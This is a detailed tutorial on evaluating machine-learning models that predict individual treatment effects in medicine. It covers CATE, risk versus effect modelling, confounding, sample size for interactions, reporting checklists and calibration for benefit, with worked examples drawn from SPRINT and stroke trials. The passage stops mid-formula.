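# How to judge whether a machine-learning model of treatment effect can guide decisions for individual patients

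## What a treatment-effect model predicts

A treatment-effect model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how much a treatment would change the outcome of a patient with given characteristics, compared with no treatment or an alternative. Its inputs are facts known before the treatment decision, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan. Its output is the estimated difference in outcome, such as a reduction of four percentage points in the chance of dying within five years. Researchers fit these models to data from randomised trials, which assign treatment at random, or to observational data such as hospital records and disease registries, where doctors and patients choose the treatment.

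Most clinical prediction models instead estimate how a patient will fare. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with diabetes. A conventional model gives the probability that a patient will develop the disease, while a treatment-effect model gives the change in that probability if the patient takes an antidiabetic drug.

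### Potential outcomes and the effect that nobody observes

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the potential-outcomes framework, which supplies the usual vocabulary. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, where Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. The patient's own treatment effect is Y(0) − Y(1), so a positive number means benefit. The effect is 1 for someone the treatment saves, 0 for someone whose outcome it does not change, and −1 for someone it kills.

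We can observe a patient's outcome with the treatment or without it, but not both. A patient who took the drug and survived might have survived without it, and no record can show whether they would have. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and neither a larger data set nor a better algorithm removes it. This is one reason methods researchers rely on simulated patients, for whom they can generate both outcomes, as *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* does.

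Averages are within reach. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(0) − Y(1) over a whole population: if 12% of untreated and 9% of treated trial patients die, the estimate is 3 percentage points. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean among patients who share the recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]

Treatment-effect models estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics. If 100 patients have identical records and a CATE of a 5-percentage-point reduction in deaths, the treatment may save five of them and leave 95 unaffected, or it may save 15 and kill ten. A trial would yield the same death rates in both cases. For this reason, *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* (Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) generally avoids the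 phrase "individual treatment effect", which is common in the literature. A patient also has no single true CATE, because the value depends on which characteristics the model includes. A model that adds kidney function to age and sex compares the patient with a different group of people, so its estimate may differ and still be correct.

### Predicting the outcome is not predicting the effect

A model can predict survival accurately and still lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from the tumour's growth rate. The model correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so a doctor might spare them palliative radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients who would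 benefit most from it. Without the treatment their survival worsens, and the model still looks accurate because it predicted poor survival.

Two models that both take the treatment into account can differ in the same way. Suppose a trial enrols equal numbers of older and younger patients and gives a drug to half of each group.

| | Older: risk of death without drug | Older: with drug | Older: benefit | Younger: risk of death without drug | Younger: with drug | Younger: benefit |
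|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 16% | 14% | 2 points |
| Model A | 44% | 34% | 10 points | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Model B | 36% | 34% | 2 points | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The two models predict death equally well. Every prediction from both models misses the true risk by four points, so their average squared error is the same. Both rank the four kinds of patient in the same order and match the true average death rate in each arm (28% without the drug, 22% with it). But within each age group, Model A's errors go in the same direction in both arms, so they cancel when one risk is subtracted from the other to estimate the benefit. Model B's errors go in opposite directions and add up, which swaps the predicted benefits of the two age groups. If a hospital reserves the drug for patients with a predicted benefit of at least five points, the older group gets it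 under Model A and the younger group under Model B. With 1,000 patients in each age group, a total of 460 die if the hospital uses Model A and 540 if it uses Model B.

Something close to this occurs in real data. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* (Basu, Sussman and colleagues, 2017) used two methods of choosing variables to build models from the SPRINT trial, which compared a systolic target below 120 mm Hg with one below 140. Both models of serious adverse events had a C-statistic (the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not) of 0.71, but they had no effect modifier in common. In one, the added harm of intensive treatment depended on sex, smoking, statin use, creatinine and blood lipids. In the other, it depended only on the number of blood pressure drugs the patient already took. In ACCORD-BP, a similar trial in people with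 type 2 diabetes, the second model's C-statistic fell to 0.60, and the patients with the lowest predicted harm had the highest observed harm. That group had only 30 people, so this result is less reliable than the drop in the C-statistic.

A patient's prognosis is not a substitute for an estimate of treatment effect either. The 2026 review *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* cites an analysis of ten randomised trials of the cancer drug atezolizumab. The investigators used machine learning to build a prognosis score and tested whether the drug's efficacy varied with it. In most of the trials that supported the drug's approved uses, they found no stable, significant interaction between the score and treatment.

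### Absolute and relative scales

Whether a treatment effect varies between patients depends on the scale used to measure it. If a drug lowers a patient's risk of death from 40% to 30%, the absolute effect is 10 percentage points and the relative effect is a reduction of one quarter. For a patient whose risk is 4%, the same relative effect lowers the risk to 3%, an absolute effect of 1 percentage point. There is therefore effect modification, a real difference in treatment effect between patients with different characteristics, on the absolute scale but not on the relative one.

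Trials tend to report relative measures such as odds ratios and hazard ratios. Decisions turn on the absolute scale, because a patient has to weigh events avoided against side effects, burden and cost. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, the guidance of a 16-member expert panel, illustrate this with a hypothetical treatment that has an odds ratio of 0.75 for everyone and also causes serious harm in 1% of patients regardless of their risk. Worked out at five baseline risks, their case looks like this:

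| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment, before harm | Benefit (points) | Benefit less 1 point of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 4% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 7% | 5.3% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 11.7% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 24.3% | 5.7 | 4.7 |

A large trial in patients with an average risk of 7% would show a benefit overall, but patients with a risk below about 4% would be worse off taking the treatment. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025), a review of models built since the PATH Statement, describes a similar case in an analysis of surgery for localised prostate cancer. Surgery cut the rate of death from the disease by nearly half (hazard ratio 0.55), with no sign that the ratio changed with baseline risk. For the lowest-risk quarter of present-day patients, this amounts to an absolute reduction of about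 0.2 percentage points over 15 years.

### Risk modelling and effect modelling

The PATH Statement distinguishes two ways of turning trial data into predicted effects. Risk modelling begins with an ordinary outcome model,

risk = f(α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ),

where f converts a weighted sum of patient characteristics, the linear predictor lp, into a probability. The analyst then asks how the treatment effect changes along that one score, by fitting

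risk = f(α + β_t·t + β_lp·lp + δ·lp·t),

with t equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. If δ is zero, the relative effect is the same for everyone and absolute benefit varies only because baseline risk does. The approach assumes that whatever matters for the effect runs through overall risk. Two patients with the same score receive the same predicted benefit, even if one owes the score to age and the other to diabetes.

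Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, apply the steps to 3,010 patients from the Third International Stroke Trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. They used baseline data, but not treatment, to predict each patient's chance of being alive and independent at six months. They then tested the interaction between treatment and the linear predictor, divided the patients into quarters by predicted chance, and compared the arms within each quarter. The trial showed no overall benefit, but the interaction was strong (P = 0.0003). The drug appeared to help patients with a poor outlook and possibly to harm those with a good one. Kent and colleagues urge caution with such findings, because risk modelling is best supported when a trial has shown an overall effect. They also advise against building the risk model on the untreated arm alone.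 Such a model fits the untreated patients slightly too well, and the resulting mismatch between arms looks like a treatment effect that varies with risk.

Effect modelling lets individual characteristics change the effect directly:

risk = f(α + β_t·t + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + δ₁x₁t + … + δₚxₚt)

The δ terms are treatment interactions. To predict the effect for a patient, we run the model twice, with t = 0 and with t = 1, and subtract one result from the other. Basu and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old Black man with a blood pressure of 140/90 who used to smoke and takes a statin. Their preferred model puts his five-year risk of a cardiovascular event at 5.4% under standard treatment and 3.5% under intensive treatment, a predicted reduction of 1.9 percentage points. A companion model predicts that intensive treatment would raise his risk of a serious adverse event by 2.0 percentage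 points.

Effect modelling can find differences in effect that a risk score hides, but it assumes that the data are rich enough to estimate every δ. Most trials enrol enough patients to detect an average effect but far too few to detect differences in it. Selby and colleagues judged 20 of 23 claims of varying effects from risk models credible, against 10 of 31 from effect models. Part of that gap arises because their criteria favour testing few modifiers with prior evidence behind them, and a single risk score meets that standard almost automatically. Seven reports applied both approaches to the same data, which perhaps makes them a better comparison. Effect modelling added something new in only one, an analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where the benefit depended on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that the risk model had left out.

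### How the common estimators work

Machine-learning versions of effect modelling use flexible algorithms in place of interaction terms chosen by the analyst. Several are "meta-learners", methods that use any outcome-prediction algorithm to estimate treatment effects.

A **T-learner** fits one outcome model to the treated patients and another to the untreated, then estimates a new patient's treatment effect as the difference between the two predictions. The method is simple and flexible, but each model makes its own errors, and these may not cancel, as Model B in the example above shows. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that the problem grows when one arm is much smaller than the other.

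**One model with treatment as an input (S-learner).** A single model learns from all patients, with treatment as one more variable, and the analyst switches that variable on and off to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In a regression, the analyst has to specify the interactions between treatment and other variables; a tree-based method or neural network can learn them from the data. Pooling the arms makes the predictions more stable. However, *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) notes that an algorithm with dozens of stronger predictors to choose from may make little use of the treatment variable, which pulls predicted effects towards zero.

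**The R-learner.** This method aims at the effect itself. It first estimates m(x), the expected outcome of a patient with characteristics x regardless of treatment, and e(x), the probability that such a patient receives the treatment. It then looks for the function τ(x) that minimises

Σ [ (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) + (tᵢ − e(xᵢ))·τ(xᵢ) ]²

plus a penalty for complexity. (The plus sign inside the brackets follows from counting deaths avoided as positive; most papers have a minus.) In words, the method takes the part of each outcome that baseline characteristics fail to explain, and asks how much of it goes with having received the treatment. Moderate errors in m and e do limited damage, because they enter the result only as products.

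A causal forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits patients where treatment effects, rather than outcomes, appear to differ. To estimate the effect for a new patient, the forest compares outcomes between treated and untreated patients who often land in the same final branch as the new patient (*Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials*, 2026). "Honest" forests use one subsample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that a chance difference that led to a split does not also inflate the estimate. Of the 28 machine-learning analyses in the review by Selby and colleagues, 13 used causal forests.

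There is no firm rule for choosing among these methods. Bi and colleagues conclude from benchmark studies that too much flexibility is usually a greater danger than too little, because when true effects vary little, unconstrained models produce spurious variation and models that shrink towards a common effect do better. They leave open whether the newest methods, neural networks pre-trained on large collections of simulated data sets, have the same problem.

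### What randomisation guarantees, and what observational data need instead

None of these algorithms can distinguish a treatment effect from a difference between the kinds of people who get treated. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients but only 20 of 100 mild ones. Then 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. The drug looks harmful even though it lowers the risk in both groups, because severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome.

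A causal reading of the data rests on three conditions:

- Exchangeability (or unconfoundedness): among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who receives the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- Positivity: patients of every kind have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.
- Consistency: the outcome on record is the potential outcome under the treatment the patient actually received. This requires a well-defined treatment; a companion condition is that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

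Randomisation ensures exchangeability because treatment assignment does not depend on prognosis, and positivity because every participant has a known chance of receiving each treatment. It does not ensure consistency, which can fail if, for example, vaccinating one participant protects another. It also does not prevent chance imbalances, which can be large in a small subgroup.

With observational data, exchangeability is the medical assumption that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No test on the data can confirm it. Analysts can adjust for severity if someone recorded it, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression of frailty. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* relies on such adjustment to extend PATH-style risk modelling to health databases. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that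 an omitted confounder can reverse the sign of an estimate. Positivity is easier to check, though Bi and colleagues caution that overlap can look adequate in the full sample and fail within the subgroup of interest. If nearly everyone over 85 with kidney failure went untreated, a predicted effect for such a patient is extrapolation.

### Overfitting and the division of the data

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data along with patterns that would recur in other patients. Treatment-effect models are especially prone to this because they estimate differences between noisy quantities. Suppose a drug has no effect, 20% of patients die with or without it, and each subgroup has 100 patients split evenly between the two arms. In more than a third of these subgroups, the death rates in the two arms will differ by eight points or more by chance alone. A flexible algorithm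 that searches thousands of possible subgroups will find many such differences and report large benefits for some patients and large harms for others.

A fair test of a model uses patients it was not trained on, so the analyst divides the data by role. Training data are used to fit the model, and validation data are used to choose between versions of it. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the development data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for checking. The results help the analyst decide, for example, how many variables to keep or how strongly to shrink the effects. Because these choices depend on the validation results, those results gradually stop being an independent check on the model. The analyst therefore leaves a separate test set untouched until every choice is final, and uses it only once.

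External validation tests a finished model on patients from another trial, hospital, country or period. Basu and colleagues selected variables and coefficients by cross-validation within the 9,069 SPRINT participants, then tested the model on 4,498 participants in ACCORD-BP. They first re-estimated the baseline risk from the ACCORD-BP data, because people with diabetes have more cardiovascular events. The comparison therefore tested the coefficients from SPRINT, but not the absolute risk the original model would have predicted for a new patient with diabetes.

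## Reading the claim and checking that the data can support it

For the 65-year-old man in the earlier example, the SPRINT models predict that aiming for the lower blood pressure target would raise his risk of serious adverse events over five years by about as much as it would lower his cardiovascular risk. Whether he should aim for that target also depends on how he weighs the two kinds of event, whether five years is the period he cares about, and whether he resembles the people in the trial. Before checking the model's accuracy, a reviewer should therefore write down what the model is meant to decide and ask whether the data could support that claim.

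### Writing down the claim

A complete claim specifies the decision, the patients, the treatment and its comparator, the outcome, the time horizon and the decision threshold, which is the smallest benefit that would justify the treatment's harms, burden and cost. All of this usually fits in one sentence, such as this one for an invented drug: "In adults admitted with severe pneumonia, the model identifies those in whom adding the drug to usual care lowers the risk of death within 90 days by at least 5 percentage points, so that doctors can avoid giving it to the others." If a paper doesn't give enough information to write such a sentence, readers can't tell what a good accuracy score would prove.

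The comparator is easy to overlook. Selby and colleagues found that 25 of 41 effect-modelling analyses compared active treatments with each other. In these analyses, a predicted effect of zero means that two treatments work equally well for the patient, but it doesn't show whether either is better than no treatment.

A model's outcome and time horizon can reverse which treatment looks better. One trial in the same review compared a coil threaded through the arteries with a surgical clip for repairing a burst blood vessel around the brain. Coiling gave better odds of good function at two months (odds ratio 1.5), while clipping cut the rate of rebleeding or retreatment over ten years by 70%. The analysts modelled both outcomes and identified 6% of patients for whom clipping had a strong long-term advantage with almost no loss of early function.

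Even when a treatment works well on average, its effect in some patients can fall below the threshold for treating them. In outpatients with cancer, the anticoagulant apixaban halved the rate of blood clots (hazard ratio 0.49), but the two-thirds of participants with a baseline risk below 8% had no benefit and more bleeding. Effects can also vary between patients but all stay on the same side of the threshold, in which case everyone should receive the same treatment and a model isn't needed to choose it.

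### How large a trial the claim needs

Suppose a trial randomises 1,000 patients equally to a drug or usual care, and about 30% of them die. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is

SE(average effect) = √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.3 × 0.7/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. Now suppose that the model predicts more benefit for the older half of the patients than for the younger half. Each half has only 250 patients per arm, so its own effect has a standard error of 4.1 points. The claim concerns the difference between the two effects, and the errors of both halves enter into it:

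SE(difference in effect) = √(4 × 0.3 × 0.7/250) ≈ 0.058.

The standard error of the difference is 5.8 points, twice that of the average effect, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 points in each direction.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) works out what the doubling means for a trial with 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting its average effect. A trial has that power when the true average effect is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 8 points here. The table applies Gelman's reasoning to the 1,000-patient trial, with effects rounded to whole points.

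| True benefit in the two halves | Difference between them | Chance that 1,000 patients reveal it | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 points | 16 (twice the average effect) | 80% | 1,000 |
| 12 and 4 points | 8 (equal to the average effect) | 29% | 4,000 |
| 10 and 6 points | 4 (half the average effect) | 10% | 16,000 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Halving the size of the interaction quadruples the number again, to 16 times as many, because the number of patients required rises with the square of the precision required. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same fourfold steps, from 664 participants to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction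 shrinks.

Gelman's figure of 16 times the sample size needed for a main effect assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Readers objected that nothing guarantees this, and he agreed that it was only a useful starting point. In his 2023 post on the same question, effects of 25 and 15 need 16 times the sample, while effects of 30 and 10 need four times. A reviewer should therefore write down the two effects and avoid phrases such as "a moderate interaction".

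Low power also inflates the differences that do reach statistical significance. If the true difference between the halves is 4 points, one trial in ten will detect it, and the estimates from those trials will average about 14 points, because only an overestimate can reach significance. A large difference reported from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the true difference is large.

The same arithmetic can start from the decision. Suppose that the average benefit is 8 points and the threshold is 5. With two equal halves, one can fall below 5 only if the other rises above 11, so the model is useful only if the effects differ by more than 6 points. For a difference D and an outcome risk p, the number of patients needed for 80% power is roughly

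N ≈ (2.8 × 4 × √(p(1 − p)) / D)².

With p = 0.3 and D = 0.06, this gives about 7,300 patients. The 1,000-patient trial would have an 18% chance of detecting the difference.

These figures assume a single split into equal halves, chosen in advance, and most real claims are harder to support. If the patients who supposedly respond differently make up a tenth of the trial, the standard error of the difference rises from 5.8 to 9.7 points. Effects on rare outcomes are also harder to detect. A treatment that prevents a quarter of deaths lowers a 30% risk of death by 7.5 points, well above the overall effect's standard error of 2.9. It lowers a 5% risk by 1.25 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4.

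Searching for effect modifiers also risks false positives. The median effect-modelling analysis in the Selby review had 2,294 patients and 17 candidate effect modifiers. If none of the 17 mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 58%. Shrinkage and cross-validation can reduce a model's reliance on such results, but they cannot make up for having too few patients.

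Regression output can obscure this, because the size of a coefficient depends on how the analyst codes the variables. Gelman simulated 1,000 observations and analyzed them under three codings. With treatment and sex coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the standard errors were 0.63 for the main effect of treatment and 1.26 for the interaction. With 0 and 1, the standard error for treatment rose to 0.89, because the coefficient then measured the effect in only one sex. With −1 and 1, both standard errors were 0.31, although the data were no more informative. The solution is to convert every interaction into a difference in benefit between two named groups, in percentage points, before judging its size or precision.

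### How confounding imitates effect modification

Confounding in observational data can make a treatment's effect appear to differ between patients when it does not. Observational databases can supply tens of thousands of patients, but a larger sample only makes these false differences look more certain.

Suppose that a drug lowers every patient's risk of death by exactly 5 points. Half the patients are frail, and the drug cuts their risk from 40% to 35%. The others are fit, and their risk falls from 20% to 15%. The records contain age but not frailty. What a model learns about an age group then depends on how doctors choose whom to treat in that group:

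| Who receives the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of fit and half of frail patients | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 80% of fit and 20% of frail patients | 36% | 19% | 17 points |
| 20% of fit and 80% of frail patients | 24% | 31% | −7 points |

If doctors spare frail older patients the side effects but reserve the drug for the frailest of the young, a model will predict a benefit of 17 points for older people and a harm of 7 points for younger ones. None of that 24-point gap is real. In symbols, the comparison among patients with recorded characteristics x gives

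apparent effect(x) = effect among the treated(x) + b(x),

where b(x) = E[Y(0) | untreated, x] − E[Y(0) | treated, x]. The term b(x) measures how much worse the untreated patients would have fared than the treated ones if nobody had received the drug. If b(x) is the same for everyone, it biases the average effect but leaves the differences between patients intact. If b(x) varies with x, it looks like effect modification.

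A randomised trial can expose the error if the analyst compares its two arms separately among the patients predicted to gain and among those predicted to lose, and if the trial is large enough for that comparison. Checking only the average benefit would miss the error in this example. With equal numbers of older and younger patients, the model's average predicted benefit is (17 − 7)/2 = 5 points, which is exactly right even though the model is wrong about everyone.

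### A stroke model tested against a trial

A recent stroke study illustrates what a trial can and cannot confirm. In *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MAGIC, an observational cohort from five European centres, and tested it on the 500 patients of the randomised trial MR CLEAN. The treatment was thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot from a brain artery. A good outcome was a score of 2 or less, three months after the stroke, on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

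The comparator also needs checking. The abstract by Herzog and colleagues describes a choice between thrombectomy and lysis (clot-dissolving drugs), but MR CLEAN compared thrombectomy plus usual care with usual care alone.

Their method, TRAM-DAG, starts with a diagram of which variables influence which others, drawn from medical knowledge. The researchers fit a regression-like model that predicts each variable from its direct causes. They then delete the arrows leading into treatment, predict each patient's chance of a good outcome with treatment set to "no" and to "yes", and take the difference. In the diagram, the outcome depends on treatment, age, disability before the stroke and stroke severity on admission. Anything else that affected both the choice of thrombectomy and recovery, such as the delay before reaching hospital, could confound the result.

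There is good reason to worry about this in the MAGIC cohort. Among all 1,803 patients, the median severity score was 14 in those who had thrombectomy and 5 in those who did not. Herzog and colleagues restricted training to the 1,275 patients with a score of at least 6, to make the cohort more like MR CLEAN. This narrowed the gap, with medians of 15 in patients who had thrombectomy and 10 in those who did not.

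For the trial's patients, the model predicted an average benefit of 10.8 points, while the trial observed 13.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 21.9. The prediction is consistent with the trial's result, but the interval is so wide that many models' predictions would be. Herzog and colleagues also trained a version on the whole cohort, which included milder strokes, and its lower estimate fell within the interval too.

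The predicted outcomes were much less accurate than the predicted average benefit:

| | Good outcome without thrombectomy | Good outcome with thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction for trial patients | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| Observed in the trial | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |

Herzog and colleagues call the predictions "slightly over-optimistic", which seems an understatement because the predicted rate without thrombectomy is twice the observed one. As with Model A in the earlier example, the errors in the two arms largely cancel. They may also inflate the estimated benefit, because a given odds ratio produces a larger absolute difference when the starting rate is near 40% than when it is near 20%. The model's two averages imply an odds ratio of about 1.55. That ratio would give a benefit of roughly 8 percentage points at the trial's observed rate of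 19.1% without thrombectomy.

The study by Herzog and colleagues barely tests whether the effect of treatment differs between patients. Their model assumes that treatment has the same effect for everyone on the log-odds scale, a cautious choice for a data set of this size. Predicted benefits therefore vary only because patients have different chances of recovery without treatment. The model's structure also makes every predicted benefit positive, so it could not have identified a patient whom thrombectomy would harm.

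The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm the individual effects directly. Instead, they divided the treated trial patients into five groups by predicted chance of a good outcome. The groups with better predictions recovered more often, which supports the model's ranking of prognosis under treatment. It does not support the model's ranking of benefit, because testing that requires a comparison with untreated patients. They could have compared the arms within groups formed by predicted benefit, but with 500 patients, the difference in treatment effect between two halves would have had a standard error of nearly 8 points. The true difference would have had to be about 22 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also leave unobserved confounders and varying treatment effects to future work, so their conclusion that the findings support personalised decisions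 goes further than their evidence.

### What to look for in the report

Two guidelines help a reviewer find the relevant facts. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any clinical prediction model. It is explicitly not a tool for appraising quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is such a tool, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The separation is useful because a sound evaluation can give trustworthy results even about a badly built model, and good development does not make up for a poor evaluation.

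Both guidelines concern models that predict outcomes. None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI is about confounding. Its users begin by specifying the population, outcome, timing, setting and intended use, much as above, but its "comparator" is another model, not another treatment. A reviewer of a treatment-effect model therefore has to add questions, such as those in the last column below.

| What to find | TRIPOD+AI item | PROBAST+AI question | Further question for a treatment-effect model |
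|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | 3b | Applicability ratings | Which treatment decision would change? |
| Source of the data | 5a | 1.1, 1.2 | Did chance assign the treatment? If not, what guided the choice, and do the records contain it? |
| Treatments received | 6c | None | What did each arm receive, and how many patients switched? |
| Inputs to the model | 9b | 2.4 | Does every input predate the treatment decision? |
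| Outcome and time horizon | 8a | 3.1, 3.4 | Did both arms have equally complete follow-up? |
| Sample size | 10, 21 | 4.1 (development), 4.2 (evaluation) | How many patients and events did each arm have, and how large a difference in effect could they reveal? |
| Output and threshold | 15 | 4.7 | Does the model give benefit in percentage points, and who chose the threshold? |

Reports often omit these facts. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a systematic review of models for tears in the wall of the aorta, found that studies met 78.7% of the reporting items overall, but only 32.5% of the studies described the treatments patients received and only 17.5% gave a sample size calculation. A high total score can therefore hide the gaps that matter most for treatment effects. Overall reporting can also be poor. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic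 models lag behind in reporting quality*, machine-learning studies met an average of 28% of the items on the TRIPOD+AI checklist. Conventional models met 38%, but on the older TRIPOD checklist, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

When a report lacks the facts needed to answer a PROBAST+AI question, a reviewer should answer "no information" rather than give a favorable answer, and may have to rate the model "unclear" overall. Moons and colleagues allow assessors to lower the overall rating of a model without external validation from high to low risk of bias if its developers used a large data set and validated the model internally. This rule may be too lenient for treatment-effect models, because a data set that is large for predicting outcomes may still be far too small for estimating differences in treatment effect.

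### How published models have fared

The best overview of real models is the review by Selby and colleagues, in its final version of July 2025. They looked for analyses of randomised trials that cited the PATH Statement between January 2020 and July 2024 and used several patient characteristics together to predict treatment effects. They found 65 reports covering 162 trials. Seven reports used both risk and effect modelling, which brought the total to 72 analyses. They rated each claim that effects varied using criteria adapted from ICEMAN, an instrument for judging the credibility of effect modification. They then assessed whether the differences were large enough to justify treating patients differently.

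| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claim judged credible | 20 | 10 |
| Credible and clinically important | 15 | 9 |

Credible claims make up 87% of the positive risk analyses (65% of all risk analyses) and 32% of the positive effect analyses (24% of all effect analyses).

Sample size explains much of the gap. In 13 of the 23 positive risk analyses, effects varied on the absolute scale but not on the relative one. This finding doesn't require a large interaction, because the analyst can estimate a single relative effect from the whole trial. A trial of ordinary size is rarely large enough to test well whether that relative effect is the same for everyone. In the other ten analyses, the relative effect also seemed to change with risk, and the reviewers judged eight of those claims credible.

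Among effect models, the analyses judged credible were almost always the externally validated ones. Ten of the 31 positive analyses included a test of the predictions in a separate set of patients, and the reviewers judged nine of them credible. They judged only one of the other 21 credible, a model of angina relief that considered a few modifiers with strong prior evidence. The scoring partly explains this contrast, because Selby and colleagues usually raised a model's rating to "moderate" if it performed well in external patients. Models that fail such a test may also go unpublished.

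Treatment effects can differ between patients even when a trial finds no overall effect, but claims of such differences deserve particular suspicion. Researchers applied effect modelling to 12 such trials and claimed varying effects in 11, but reviewers found only three of those claims credible. One of the three concerned oxygen targets for patients on ventilators. The model, built in one trial and tested in a second, identified some patients who did better with lower targets and others who did better with higher ones.

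The review is limited to work that cited the PATH Statement, and two of the review's four authors had close ties to that guidance. Rating credibility involves judgement, and the reviewers initially disagreed more often about credibility and clinical importance than about other items, though they resolved their differences in discussion.

Some of the strongest evidence of fragility is independent of those ratings. Two teams applied causal forests to data from SPRINT and ACCORD-BP; one found that the effect of intensive blood pressure treatment varied between patients, and the other did not. Two analyses of a trial of the anticoagulants dabigatran and warfarin also disagreed. One reported three characteristics that changed the effect, while the other used four machine-learning algorithms and found no evidence that the effect varied. When researchers compared algorithms on trials in acute respiratory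 distress syndrome, the evidence for varying effects changed even within a single algorithm when they altered the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts its calculations.

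## Measuring whether predicted effects match observed effects

When two runs of the same algorithm disagree about which patients benefit, a fair way to choose between them is to compare their predictions with the effects observed in trial patients whose data neither run has used. A treatment effect can't be observed in a single patient, so every measure below compares predictions with differences in outcomes between treated and untreated patients, in groups or in pairs.

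Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, distinguish calibration for benefit, which is how closely predicted effects match observed effects in size, from discrimination for benefit, which is how well a model ranks patients who gain more above those who gain less. As with Models A and B earlier, a model that predicts outcomes well may still lack either quality. In the paper's simulated trial, the model that predicted outcomes better made errors in predicted benefit more than three times as large as the other model's.

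This section uses one invented example to illustrate all the measures. A finished model predicts how much a drug lowers each patient's risk of death, and a randomised trial of 3,000 new patients tests the model's predictions. The model sorts the patients into three equal groups, each with 500 patients per arm.

| Group | Predicted gain | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Observed gain |
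|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 point | 100 (20%) | 85 (17%) | 3 points |
| Middle | 4 points | 100 (20%) | 80 (16%) | 4 points |
| High | 9 points | 100 (20%) | 75 (15%) | 5 points |

Suppose for now that the observed gains are the true gains. The model ranks the groups correctly, but it exaggerates the differences between them. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted gain of at least 2 points, they withhold the drug from the low group, where it would prevent 30 deaths per 1,000 patients.

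### The average effect and the sorted groups

Mean calibration compares two averages:

mean calibration error = observed average effect − average predicted effect.

Here it is 4 − 4.67, or about −0.7 points. The observed average has a standard error of 1.4 points, so this difference is no reason to doubt the model's average. The measure detects a model that predicts too much or too little benefit for everyone. It misses errors that cancel, such as this model's 2-point underestimate of the drug's benefit in the low group and 4-point overestimate in the high group. Analysts can also guarantee a good result unintentionally. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, point out that adjusting a logistic model's intercept separately in each arm of the test data makes the two averages match exactly.

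Sorted-group effects show where the errors lie. The analyst applies the finished model to every test patient, ranks the patients by predicted effect, cuts the ranking into K groups and compares the two arms within each group. For group k, between the cut-offs c₍ₖ₋₁₎ and cₖ, the quantity of interest is

τₖ = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | c₍ₖ₋₁₎ ≤ τ̂(X) < cₖ],

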